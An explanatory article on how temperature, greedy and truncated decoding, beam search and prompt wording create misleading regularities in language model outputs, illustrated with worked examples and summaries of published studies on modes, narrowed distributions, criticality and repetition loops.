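# How decoding settings and prompt choice create false patterns in language model outputs

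## A model's probabilities and the procedure that turns them into text

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. When a user types a question to an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude, the model computes how probable each possible continuation is, and a separate procedure picks the words that appear on the screen. Researchers usually look for regularities in those words and draw conclusions about the model. However, some of those regularities come from the procedure that picked the words, the wording of the question, or the researcher's choice of what to report.

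Suppose a researcher asks a model to name, in a one-word answer, the Italian city a traveller should visit first. The model assigns Florence a probability of 40%, Rome 35%, Venice 15% and all other answers together 10%. The researcher sets the temperature, which controls how strongly the procedure favours probable words, to 0, so the procedure always takes the most probable word. She asks twenty times and gets Florence every time, which looks like a firm preference. If the procedure had drawn answers in proportion to their probabilities, she could have expected Florence about eight times, and the chance of getting it all twenty times would have been 0.4²⁰, or roughly one in 91 million.

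### Tokens, prompts and the output distribution

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. The prompt is all the text the model receives before it starts to write. In a chat product, this is more than the user's question. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run, note that it can also include system instructions, earlier conversation, retrieved documents and the results of software tools. Two people who type the same question into two products probably send different prompts.

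Given a prompt, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. The procedure picks a token and adds it to the text, and the model computes a fresh set of probabilities for the token after that. The loop stops when the procedure picks a special token that marks the end. The output distribution is the set of probabilities that the model assigns, in this way, to all possible continuations of one prompt. The chain rule of probability connects the single steps to the whole text. For a prompt x and a text made of the tokens y₁, y₂, …, yₙ:

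p(y₁ … yₙ | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it. If "Florence" consists of the tokens "Flor" and "ence", the model might assign 0.42 to "Flor", then 0.98 to "ence", then 0.97 to the end token. The product is about 0.40, the figure in the example.

A model's output distribution is too large to write out in full. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) gives the number of possible hundred-token texts as about 10⁴⁷⁰ for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. At each step, the model computes only 50,000 numbers, one for each token that could follow the text so far, and it never lists the possible texts. Someone who reads twenty outputs sees at most twenty of these texts, and the decoding procedure affects which ones they see.

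### Decoding

Decoding is the procedure that picks actual tokens from the model's probabilities. It begins with raw scores. For each token i the model computes a score zᵢ, the token's logit, which can be any positive or negative number. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature. At T = 1, the formula returns the model's own probabilities. Values below 1 sharpen them, and values above 1 flatten them. Hydari and Iqbal work through the example of a customer-service program whose next token is one of four actions, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The table shows the actions' probabilities at three temperatures, along with the results of greedy decoding and of applying two kinds of truncation to the T = 1 probabilities.

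| Setting | Look up order | Escalate case | Ask for clarification | Deny request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0 (greedy) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T = 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| T = 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 |
| T = 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 |
| T = 1, top-k with k = 2 | 0.759 | 0.241 | 0 | 0 |
| T = 1, top-p with p = 0.9 | 0.649 | 0.206 | 0.145 | 0 |

The model's scores are the same in every row. Temperature changes the ratios between probabilities. At T = 1, a lookup is about 3.2 times as probable as an escalation. T = 0.5 squares that ratio, giving about 10, and T = 2 takes its square root, about 1.8. No temperature above 0 changes the ranking of the tokens or reduces any token's probability to exactly zero. Temperature is applied again at each new token, so its effect compounds over a long text.

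Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. Software usually offers it as temperature 0, which programs have to handle as a special case because the temperature formula would divide by zero. If tokens tie, the program usually takes the one that comes first in the vocabulary list. A model that assigned two answers exactly equal probability would then return the same answer every time, only because its token comes earlier in the list.

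In principle, greedy decoding gives the same output on every run, but small differences do occur. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, a law article on whether a trained model contains copies of the books it learned from, Lemley and Cooper (2026) mention differences in numerical precision and in how a large system routes requests internally. Either can change which token ranks first.

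Truncation removes improbable tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens, sets the probabilities of the others to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. Top-p, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so the number it keeps varies from step to step. In the table, top-p with p = 0.9 keeps three actions and removes the denial. A thousand runs under that setting would contain no denied request, while a thousand draws from the model's own probabilities would contain about nineteen. A tester who saw only the truncated runs could easily conclude that the model never denies a request.

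Unbiased sampling draws each token at temperature 1 with no option cut off. Aboulalaâ, who uses the older name "ancestral sampling", calls it the only rule that reproduces the model's distribution exactly, and the correct choice for studying the model itself. It reproduces the distribution because each token is drawn according to its probability given the tokens before it, and by the chain rule the product of these probabilities is the model's probability for the complete text. The same property makes unbiased sampling awkward in applications. Improbable tokens may together hold about 3% of the probability at each step, so over 500 tokens at least one of them is almost certain to appear, and the model then continues from it.

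*Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) usefully describes decoders as having their own distributions, with greedy decoding as the extreme case that puts all the probability on one token. Counts of collected outputs estimate the decoder's distribution, and they estimate the model's only where the two coincide. Greedy decoding produces the same output on every run, so counting repeated runs adds no information. In *Stochastic Beams and Where to Find Them*, Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019) similarly point out that statistical estimates can't be built from the results of beam search, a deterministic procedure that extends several probable partial texts at once.

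### Base models and chat models

Developers first train a base model, which only continues text. They adjust its parameters until it assigns high probability to the passages in a very large corpus. A base model may continue a question with an answer or with more questions, as in an exam paper. Further training turns it into a chat model, which answers as an assistant.

That further training changes the output distribution itself. Aboulalaâ describes a common form, training on human feedback, as a reweighting. Ideally, the training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(r/β) and rescales, where r is the answer's reward and β controls how closely the new model must stay to the old one. If the base model gives two answers equal probability, one has a reward higher by 1, and β is 0.5, the split moves from 50–50 to about 88–12.

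In a table of outputs, a model with a narrow output distribution can look just like a model sampled at low temperature. But this narrowness comes from the model's parameters, so it also appears under unbiased sampling. Twenty identical answers from a chat model at temperature 1, without truncation, are good evidence that its output distribution is narrow, but at temperature 0 they don't show how wide the distribution is.

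Aboulalaâ points out that a token probability estimates how often that token comes next and does not measure belief in a statement. The 40% for Florence describes what the model would write. A narrow distribution is therefore not the same as a confident judgement.

### Three claims from one set of outputs

Lemley and Cooper distinguish three things that people casually group together as "the AI": the model, which stays fixed once training ends; the decoding procedure; and the finished product, which may add its own instructions and filters. A similar distinction applies to the conclusions people draw from outputs, since the twenty Florences could be evidence for any of three claims.

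The behaviour claim is about what the system does with this prompt and these settings, for example that it answers Florence when asked in these words at temperature 0. The distribution claim is about the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs for this prompt, for example that nearly all of the probability is on Florence. The model claim is about the model's tendencies across prompts, for example that it favours Florence over Rome however the question is worded.

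The behaviour claim is true, and the record supports it well. The distribution claim is false, because the probability of Florence is 40%. The record could not have revealed this, since greedy decoding returns Florence all twenty times whether its probability is 40% or 99%. Greedy output does sometimes reflect the distribution accurately. Lemley and Cooper gave Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, the opening "Mr. and Mrs. Durs" and decoded greedily, and it produced the text of the first *Harry Potter* book word for word. The top token had a very high probability at every step, so the output was a fair picture of the distribution. They could show this because an open model's probabilities can be read directly, but the text alone would not have been enough. Failures are hard to interpret for the same reason. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) calls any failure under greedy decoding ambiguous, since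 the model may lack the ability or the decoding policy may have been a poor choice.

Supporting the model claim requires testing other prompts. Suppose the researcher had written "Where in Italy should I go first?", and the model gave Rome 45% and Florence 30% for this wording. At temperature 0, all twenty answers would have been Rome. This record and her original one would both be accurate, but they would support opposite conclusions about which city the model tends to recommend. With enough draws, unbiased sampling would have shown 40% against 35% for the original wording. That would have corrected the distribution claim but left the model claim as weak as before. A model has a separate output distribution for every prompt, so anyone who makes a model claim also has to say which range of prompts it covers.

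The behaviour claim is equally important. If a travel company builds the model into its app with the original wording at temperature 0, the app will tell all of its first 10,000 users to start in Florence. With unbiased sampling, it would have told about 4,000 of them to start there. When a product runs at fixed settings, the pattern is its behaviour, so a hotel owner in Rome has good reason to treat it as real. Temperature 0 is the right setting for an audit of the app because it is the one users get.

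Providers often fix the sampling settings. According to Aboulalaâ, the Chinese company DeepSeek reports a temperature of 0.6 for its web interface, the makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do not disclose theirs, and several leading models now reject any sampling values other than the defaults. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, states in its documentation that it ignores temperature, top-p and top-k for Claude Opus 4.7. Researchers who requested temperature 0 there could therefore unknowingly report a setting that was not used. Developers have also lost other controls. According to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, they can neither switch off the reasoning feature nor supply the opening words of an answer. The thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* on OpenAI's developer forum includes an error message refusing requests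 for token probabilities from reasoning models. An outsider can establish the behaviour claim fairly easily for such systems, but the distribution claim is much harder to establish because the outsider can neither read the probabilities nor be sure of sampling from them without distortion.

Spurious structure is a regularity in collected outputs that comes from the procedure but that someone mistakes for a property of the model. The procedure includes the prompt, the decoder and the choice of which outputs to keep. Whether a regularity is spurious depends on the claim it is used to support, so a test has to start from the claim. The twenty Florences, for example, support the behaviour claim but not the model claim. An absence can also be spurious, as when top-p removed the denied requests. Spurious structure comes from the temperature, the path that decoding takes through the possible continuations,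 the wording and format of the prompt, and the researcher's selection of prompts, settings and outputs.

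## How temperature changes what appears

The effect of temperature on a single token is easy to calculate. Suppose the question about Italian cities has only three possible answers, each one token long, and the model assigns Florence a probability of 0.40, Rome 0.35 and Venice 0.25. Applying temperature T amounts to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. At T = 0.5 the power is 2. The squares are 0.16, 0.1225 and 0.0625, which add up to 0.345, so Florence's probability rises from 0.40 to 0.16/0.345, or about 0.46.

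| Setting | Florence | Rome | Venice |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 2 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| T = 1 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| T = 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| T = 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In twenty runs at T = 1, a researcher should expect about eight Florences, seven Romes and five Venices. At T = 0.1, she should expect about sixteen Florences and four Romes. Venice has a 25% probability at T = 1, but at T = 0.1 there is an 87% chance that it never appears in twenty runs. As before, greedy decoding returns Florence every time, even though Florence leads Rome by only five percentage points at T = 1.

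The smaller the top answer's lead, the lower the temperature must be before the answers look unanimous. Florence is 1.14 times as probable as Rome at T = 1, and the ratio grows to about 3.8 at T = 0.1. Florence would reach 99% only at about T = 0.03. If there were just two answers, at 0.60 and 0.40, the top answer would have 98% at T = 0.1. A researcher who works at T = 0.1 could therefore conclude that one question is settled and another is open, when the top answer has a moderate lead on the first and a slight lead on the second.

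Temperatures above 1 distort in the opposite direction, by flattening the distribution. If three answers have probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, sampling at T = 2 produces them about 70%, 22% and 7% of the time. These samples make the model look undecided, even though it gives one answer a probability of 0.90.

A researcher who knows the temperature can undo the distortion for one-token answers. If she counts 79 Florences and 21 Romes in a hundred runs at T = 0.1, the ratio is 3.76, and raising it to the power 0.1 gives 1.14, the ratio of the model's own probabilities. She learns almost nothing about Venice, which appears too rarely to count. This correction fails for longer answers, because no single power relates the frequencies of the texts to their probabilities under the model.

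### Sharpening tokens and sharpening texts

Low temperature makes the probable tokens more probable at each step, but sampling at T = 0.5 is not equivalent to squaring the probability of every complete text and rescaling. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove this and call the belief that the two are equivalent a common misconception. They use the term "power distribution" for the result of raising whole-text probabilities to a power α and rescaling. The matching token-wise temperature is T = 1/α.

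Suppose someone asks a model where in Italy to go first. The answer opens with "That depends on" with probability 0.6, followed by one of ten roughly equally likely endings, such as the season or the budget. It opens with "Florence" with probability 0.4, and only one ending can follow. In this example, every opening and every ending is a single token. Each of the ten vague answers has a probability of about 0.06, and the Florence answer has 0.40.

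Token-wise sampling at T = 0.5 squares the probabilities of the two openings, which gives 0.36 for the vague one and 0.16 for the other, so it picks the vague opening 0.36/0.52, or 69%, of the time. Squaring the probabilities of the complete texts instead gives 0.0036 for each of the ten vague answers, or 0.036 in total, and 0.16 for the Florence answer, which then appears 0.16/0.196, or 82%, of the time.

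| Procedure | All ten vague answers | Each vague answer | Florence answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased sampling | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.40 |
| Token-wise, T = 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| Whole texts squared | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.82 |

Greedy decoding always opens with "That depends on" and then picks whichever ending is slightly more probable than the others. The resulting answer has a probability of about 0.06, less than a sixth of the probability of the Florence answer. A researcher working at temperature 0 would report that the model avoids recommending a city, although the most probable answer recommends Florence.

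The two procedures add and square in a different order. An opening's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts y that begin with it. Token-wise sampling adds them first and then raises the sum to a power, while the power distribution raises each text's probability to the power and then adds. An opening's weight before rescaling is therefore:

token-wise sampling: (Σ p(y))^α

power distribution: Σ p(y)^α

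Ten texts with probability 0.06 each sum to 0.6, but their squares sum to only 0.036. Compared with whole-text sharpening, low temperature therefore favours openings with many unlikely continuations. It amplifies the most likely opening, however that opening's probability is divided among continuations, so it has no bias towards vagueness as such. If "Florence" had held 0.6 and "That depends on" 0.4, T = 0.5 would have increased Florence's share. But a stock phrase can be the most likely opening because it suits many answers.

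*Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) later quantified the gap by proving that the power distribution equals low-temperature sampling with one correction, which multiplies each candidate token's weight by a factor for what could follow. This factor is the sum of the probabilities of every possible continuation, each raised to the power α. In the example, it is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1 for the vague opening and 1 for Florence. The two procedures are the same at the last token because nothing follows it.

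Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, write the same correction in terms of Rényi entropy, a measure of how evenly probability spreads over a set of continuations. For two candidate tokens a and b:

odds of a against b (power distribution) = odds of a against b (token-wise) × exp((1 − α)(Hₐ − H_b))

H is the Rényi entropy of order α of the continuations after each token. It is log 10 for ten equally likely endings and 0 for one certain ending. With α = 2, the multiplier is 1/10, which reduces the odds in favour of the vague opening from 2.25 to 0.225 and gives the 82% for Florence.

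Choosing a different temperature does not generally repair the mismatch. Token-wise sampling rescales the probabilities at every step, using a divisor that depends on the text so far. In the example, the divisor for the ending is 0.1 after "That depends on" and 1 after "Florence", and dividing by 0.1 boosts the vague answers tenfold. Zenn and Geiping (2026) point out in *When are likely answers right?* that no single temperature reproduces the power distribution unless these divisors are identical for every beginning the model could produce. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026) note in *Reasoning with Sampling* (not the Karan and Du paper of the same title) that the two distributions can differ almost completely, even for texts of two tokens. If the vague opening had a probability of 0.99 and a million equal endings, token-wise sampling at T = 0.5 would produce it 99.99% of the time, while squaring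 whole-text probabilities would leave it about 1%.

The difference also affects what a model appears able to do. Karan and Du built an approximate sampler for the power distribution. It repeatedly cuts a draft at a random point, rewrites everything after the cut, and accepts or rejects the new version partly by comparing the probabilities of the two complete texts. On the mathematics benchmark MATH500, base models decoded this way did nearly as well as models further trained with rewards for correct answers, and they did better on some other tasks, including programming. Someone who tested these base models only with ordinary sampling would have underrated them.

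More probable text is not reliably better, so a low-temperature answer is not necessarily the model's best. Zenn and Geiping compared eight decoding methods on six benchmarks. Within a benchmark, a model was often right on the questions it answered with high probability. But changing the method or its settings to produce more probable answers did not reliably raise accuracy, and among several answers to the same question, probability was a poor predictor of which were correct.

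### Why the most probable text is unusual

As α grows, the power distribution concentrates on the mode, the single most probable complete text. Unbiased sampling almost never produces it when the text is long and the model has real alternatives at each step. Aboulalaâ considers a model whose leading token always has a probability of 0.45. A text that takes the leading token every time has a probability of 0.45⁷ after seven tokens, or about 1 in 268. After ten tokens it is about 1 in 2,900, and after a hundred about 1 in 5 × 10³⁴. (The paper prints smaller probabilities, which fit a leading token at 0.42.)

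The mode is rare, as any particular long text is, but it can also be unlike nearly everything else the model writes. *MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023), where MAP is the technical name for searching for the mode, describes a hypothetical model that writes hundred-word stories and misspells each word with probability 1/10. The most probable story contains no errors, because each word is more likely to be right than wrong. Sampled stories contain ten errors on average, and only 0.9¹⁰⁰ of them, about 1 in 38,000, contain none. (The paper gives 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which is the chance that every word is wrong.) A reader who saw only the mode would wrongly conclude that the model always spells correctly.

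In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) measured how unusual such texts are in machine translation. They trained models to translate between English and German, with about 5.9 million sentence pairs, and between English and Nepali or Sinhala, with very few. For every input sentence, they drew 1,000 unbiased samples and checked whether the output of beam search, the usual approximation to the mode, was among them. They also added up the probabilities of the distinct translations they drew.

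| Input sentences | Inputs whose beam search output was among the 1,000 samples | Average share of total probability that the samples covered |
|---|---|---|
| Held out from the training data | 54.3–92.2% | 16.4–57.8% |
| Separate test set, English and German | 44.3–49.3% | 6.9–9.1% |
| Separate test set, English and Nepali or Sinhala | 4.8–8.4% | 0.2–0.9% |

For more than 90% of the inputs in the Nepali and Sinhala test sets, none of the 1,000 samples matched the translation a user would have received. For many inputs, all 1,000 samples were different, so no translation appeared more often than any other.

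Researchers had observed that translation systems produce overly short sentences, and many had blamed the models or their training. Eikema and Aziz found that the lengths of unbiased samples matched human translations reasonably well, while beam search outputs were usually shorter. Beam search therefore caused at least part of the shortness. The samples were also closer than beam search outputs to human translations in word frequency and word order.

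However, the samples scored lower than beam search on METEOR, an automatic measure of similarity to a human translation. On the English-to-German test set, a single sample averaged 20.5, while beam search averaged 34.9.

The mode, or most probable output, can be empty, containing only the end token. (A later section covers models asked to define an empty string.) Yoshida and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Stahlberg and Byrne in which the most probable translation was empty for 51.8% of inputs. Empty translations were rare, however, when Eikema and Aziz drew 1,000 samples per input. Between 2.8% and 33.3% of inputs, depending on the language pair and test set, produced at least one empty translation, and those inputs produced an average of 1.2 each.

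An empty output can be very improbable and still be the mode, because each complete text can be even less probable. Suppose the end token has a probability of 0.001 at the first step, while a good twenty-token answer has a probability of 0.6 at each token. The whole answer then has a probability of 0.6²⁰, or about 0.00004, so the empty output is 27 times as probable. Greedy decoding would still not return the empty output, because the end token is much less probable than the answer's first token. The mode, the greedy output and a typical sample can thus be three quite different texts, even with the same model and prompt.

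Yoshida and colleagues object to the conclusion that modes are worthless. They argue that a little noise in the training data can give even a perfect model an empty or otherwise defective mode. Suppose that, with probability ε, a training example contains one of ten equally likely bad outputs, and otherwise one of N equally likely good ones. Each bad output then has probability ε/10 and each good one (1 − ε)/N. For a short sentence with 20 good translations, a bad output becomes the mode only when ε exceeds 1/3. For a scientific abstract with 2¹⁰⁰ good versions, an ε of about 8 × 10⁻³⁰ is enough. A perfectly trained model would then have a bad mode but almost never sample it.

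Their experiments fit this account. They ran an exact search, which is guaranteed to find the mode, on several models. The mode was empty for 57.7% of the inputs to a Chinese–English translation model and for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts to LLaMA-7B, a base model from Meta. It was empty for 16% of prompts to Alpaca and 7.7% to Guanaco, two versions of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. Factual questions with a single answer tended to have a proper mode, while open-ended requests tended to have an empty one. They also searched the translation model and a story-writing model for the most probable output of a fixed length, up to twelve tokens. These outputs were nearly always fluent if the length allowed a complete sentence.

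This is a good argument for generating text by searching for the most probable output, once the search excludes defective outputs. It does not support treating the most probable output as a summary of the model. Both papers show this with models whose most probable output is empty but whose samples are almost never empty. The translation percentages come from small, specialised models, so they are not a reliable guide to current chat models, whose distributions can be much narrower.

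### Narrow distributions at temperature 1

Chat training can narrow the output distribution itself, so answers may still vary little at temperature 1. The effect is easy to measure by asking for a random number from 1 to 10, because each number should have a probability of 10%.

*Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025) tested six chat models on three number ranges, in seven languages and at six temperatures, with 100 calls for each combination. It reports that every model chose 7 most often for the range 1 to 10. GPT-4o-mini, Phi-4 and Gemini 2.0 chose it in about 80% of all cases. Mistral-7b's answers hardly differed between T = 0.1 and T = 2.0, while GPT-4o-mini, asked in Chinese, gave only one number at the lowest temperature and six different numbers at the highest.

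If a model choosing among ten numbers gave 7 a probability of 80% at T = 1 and split the rest equally among the other nine, it would answer 7 almost every time at T = 0.1 but only 40% of the time at T = 2. For 7 to keep a 91% share at T = 2, it would need a probability of about 99.9% at T = 1. If the software applies the requested temperature, a pattern that persists at T = 2 is therefore strong evidence of a very narrow distribution, while one that appears only at T = 0.1 could come from an answer that is just slightly more likely than the others.

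Researchers don't need this inference when they can read a model's probabilities directly. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) reports whole distributions instead of samples, and compares base models with versions of the same models after instruction tuning, which is training on examples of requests and good responses. In all 15 usable pairs, the distribution was less uniform after tuning. Among the tuned models, the most probable number from 1 to 5 was 3 in 30 of 33 combinations of model and condition, and from 1 to 10 it was 7 in 28 of 33. From 1 to 100, 42 was most often the most probable number. No tokens were sampled, so the decoder cannot have caused these preferences, but they still depend on the prompt, which the study held fixed.

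An even spread of numbers can also be misleading. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) compares the base version of Llama 3.1 with four versions trained further in different ways. For single numbers from 0 to 10, the base model came closest to true randomness. When the models wrote whole sequences, the numbers became much more evenly distributed. However, the most common true random sequence contained three repetitions, as did the base model's, while the most common sequence from every further-trained model contained none. Those models had spread their numbers out by avoiding repeats, which can't be detected by counting only how often each number occurred.

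The evidence for longer answers is harder to interpret. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) covers more than 70 models and 100 open-ended requests. Even at T = 2.0, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request typically exceeded 0.8, and different models often produced strikingly similar answers too. The study presents this as a failure to generate variety even under the most aggressive sampling. But the sampling also used min-p at 0.1, a form of truncation that removes every token less than a tenth as probable as the most probable one. If the software applies this cut after the temperature, T = 2.0 keeps tokens down to a hundredth of the top token's original probability. If it applies the cut first, it removes every token below a tenth of that probability, and raising the temperature cannot restore them. The repetition is probably too strong for truncation to explain all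 of it, but the 0.8 figure depends on these decoding settings as well as on the models.

Averages can also hide rare outputs. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) examines about 1.1 million poems from 16 models. Overall, the models relied heavily on a small set of words, opening phrases and rhyming pairs. But every model also had a long tail of unusual poems and a distinctive vocabulary, which measures of self-similarity can obscure. Someone who read twenty poems from one of these models could reasonably call it repetitive, but would be wrong to conclude that it can write only one kind of poem.

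Part of this sameness is already latent in the base model, before any chat training. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) follows models through successive training stages and finds strong convergence after the first stage, instruction tuning. In controlled experiments, this tuning reinforced patterns that fitted the model's existing distribution but failed to teach patterns that did not. Given certain prompts, base models also behaved like tuned models and converged on the same preferred outputs. A comparison between a base model and a chat model may therefore partly measure the difference between their prompts.

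Training can also sharpen a distribution in a way that low temperature does not. Tomihari and Sato consider the reweighting by reward described earlier when a text's reward is the logarithm of its probability under the original model. They prove that the ideal result is the power distribution with α = 1 + 1/β, where β again controls how closely the new model must stay to the old one. With β = 1, the new model at temperature 1 would produce each whole text with probability proportional to the square of its old probability. In the Italian example, it would recommend Florence 82% of the time, while the original model at T = 0.5 would answer "That depends on" 69% of the time. Ordinary chat training uses other rewards, so its effects will differ, but the example shows why it can be a mistake to treat a chat model as a base model with the temperature turned down.

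### The dispute over a critical temperature

Some researchers have proposed that generated text has a critical temperature, at which its character changes abruptly. Magnets have one too, and their atoms line up below it but not above it. Language models tend to write repetitively at low temperatures, for reasons the next section explains, and incoherently at high ones. In between, their text has statistics like those of human writing.

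*Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages* (Kühn and Rosenow, 2026) summarises two reports of such a transition. Bahamondes found that text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, became deterministic at a temperature of about 0.1. Nakaishi and colleagues labelled the parts of speech in texts from GPT-2 and another model, Pythia, and found signs of a critical point between a repetitive and an incoherent regime.

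Part of the evidence is how quickly the mutual information between two tokens falls with distance. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one token reduces uncertainty about the other. Under exponential decay, it shrinks by the same factor with each additional token of distance, while under a power law it shrinks by the same factor only when the distance doubles, so it lasts much longer. Magnets show power laws at their critical point, and human language shows them approximately, so someone who finds one in generated text may infer that the model is operating near a critical temperature.

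Kühn and Rosenow tested this inference on artificial languages with known probabilities. In their main experiment, one symbol at the top of a tree produces two symbols, each of these produces two more, and after ten levels the bottom row forms a text of 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 16. Each symbol produces its pair according to randomly chosen, fixed probabilities. They calculated the exact probability of every next token, applied the usual temperature formula and sampled complete texts. This method excludes the effects of training errors and the peculiarities of any neural network.

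A power law described how the connections decayed with distance well at every temperature tested. Raising the temperature weakened the connections and made them fall off faster, but the change was smooth. The connections did not level off at long distances, as they would in an ordered magnet, or clearly switch to exponential decay at any of these temperatures.

The tree explains why. In a simplified version with two symbols, the correlation between two tokens shrinks by a factor of q for every branch on the path that joins them, and mutual information shrinks roughly as the square of the correlation. Doubling the distance between two tokens in the text adds only about two branches to the path, so it multiplies the mutual information by q⁴, which is about 0.41 if q is 0.8. A constant factor per doubling is a power law, and it holds for any q between 0 and 1, so no special temperature is necessary.

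A power law by itself is therefore poor evidence for a critical temperature. Kühn and Rosenow acknowledge that the finding does not refute the reports about GPT-2 and Pythia. Nakaishi and colleagues also relied on other signs, such as slow convergence near the supposed transition, and they too found power laws away from the critical point. Real languages also have more varied structure than a fixed tree. The measurements are weaker at high temperatures, where so little mutual information remained above the noise that as few as three levels of the tree could be used to fit the curve, although a power law still fitted better than an exponential.

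A stronger case for a critical point would require showing that the change becomes sharper as the texts get longer, because a critical point is defined in the limit of infinite size. The comparison with magnets is also only approximate. Temperature in physics reweights complete arrangements of atoms, which corresponds to raising the probabilities of whole texts to a power, while a language model's temperature reweights one token at a time.

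## How one decoding path hides the others

The decoding procedure does not go back to change a token it has picked. All later probabilities depend on that token, so an early pick can settle matters that come up much later. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that works out who the British head of state is. If it writes that the current year is 2021, it will probably name Queen Elizabeth, and if it writes 2024, King Charles. By the time it reaches the name, one answer may have a probability close to 100%, even if the two years were equally likely. Someone who looked only at the probability of the name would greatly overestimate how likely that answer was at the start.

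A decoding path is the sequence of token choices that leads to one output. Greedy decoding follows a single path, which can represent a tiny fraction of what the model would write. Suppose a phrase has twelve tokens, and each has a probability of 0.7 given the ones before it. The whole phrase has a probability of 0.7¹², or about 1.4%. About half of all unbiased samples diverge from the phrase within the first two tokens, and a hundred samples have a 25% chance of not containing it. Greedy decoding produces it every time, because no other token can have a probability above 0.3. The table shows how quickly the phrase's probability rises as the temperature falls if a single alternative holds the remaining 0.3 at every step.

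| Setting | Probability of the top token at each step | Share of outputs with the full phrase |
|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 0.70 | 1.4% |
| T = 0.5 | 0.84 | 13% |
| T = 0.1 | 0.9998 | 99.7% |
| Greedy | 1 | 100% |

Greedy decoding can also miss a more probable text, as it did earlier when it opened with "That depends on". A small difference at the first token is enough. Suppose these are the two most probable answers to the question of where to go first in Italy:

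| Answer | First token | Second token | Third token | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Florence | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.048 |
| Start in Rome | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.054 |

Greedy decoding picks "Go", because 0.4 is more than 0.3, and the model never computes what could follow "Start". It therefore returns "Go to Florence", although "Start in Rome" is more probable. Beam search that keeps two partial texts would find the Rome answer, because "Start in" has a probability of 0.18 after two tokens and "Go to" has 0.16. Twenty greedy runs would suggest that the model favours Florence, and twenty runs of beam search would suggest Rome. In unbiased samples, each answer appears about one time in twenty. (Sharpening whole texts, as described earlier, would favour the Rome answer, but only slightly.)

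### Repetition loops

Sometimes the model repeats the same sentence until it reaches the length limit. This loop starts when repeating a passage happens to be the most probable next step. In the training data, a text that has already repeated a passage several times is more likely than other texts to repeat it again, so each repetition makes another more probable. Low-temperature decoding favors the most probable continuation, so it keeps adding copies.

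Suppose one training text in a thousand repeats a single sentence to the end, while in all other texts the next sentence repeats the last one with a probability of 0.3. A model that has learned this perfectly gives the first repetition a probability of about 0.3. Each repetition makes it more likely that the text is one of the looping ones, so by Bayes' rule the probability of another repetition rises to 0.50 after five repetitions, about 0.7 after six and 0.96 after eight. Unbiased sampling reaches five repetitions in only about one text in 300, but if every alternative to repeating has a probability below 0.3, greedy decoding always repeats the sentence and never stops.

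Holtzman and colleagues drew wide attention to such repetition in 2019, in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. They found that low-temperature sampling and beam search can produce generic, repetitive text, and they proposed top-p sampling as a remedy. Later chat models looped less, but the problem returned with reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested nine open reasoning models on problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest for high-school students. They sampled 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1. They counted a response as looping if the same run of 30 consecutive units of text (a 30-gram) appeared in it at least 20 times.

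All the models looped at low temperature, and they looped less as the temperature rose. At temperature 0, a version of Qwen with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of responses, and a version with 32 billion looped in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small model trained on the outputs of the larger QwQ-32B, looped in 30% of its responses, compared with 4% for QwQ-32B. OpenThinker3-1.5B also looped more on hard problems (51%) than on easy ones (13%).

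If the small model had learned the larger one's distribution perfectly, it would not loop much more often. Pipis and colleagues therefore suspected errors in learning, and they built an artificial task to show how such errors could cause loops. The model walks through a network from a start point to a junction with five branches, one of which leads to the goal. In the training examples, the walk moves towards the goal with a probability of 0.7 at each step and jumps back to the start with a probability of 0.3. Jumping back is easy to learn, but finding the right branch is hard. A model that can't tell the branches apart spreads the 0.7 evenly over all five, giving each 0.14. Greedy decoding then jumps back every time it reaches the junction, even though the five branches have a combined probability of 0.7.

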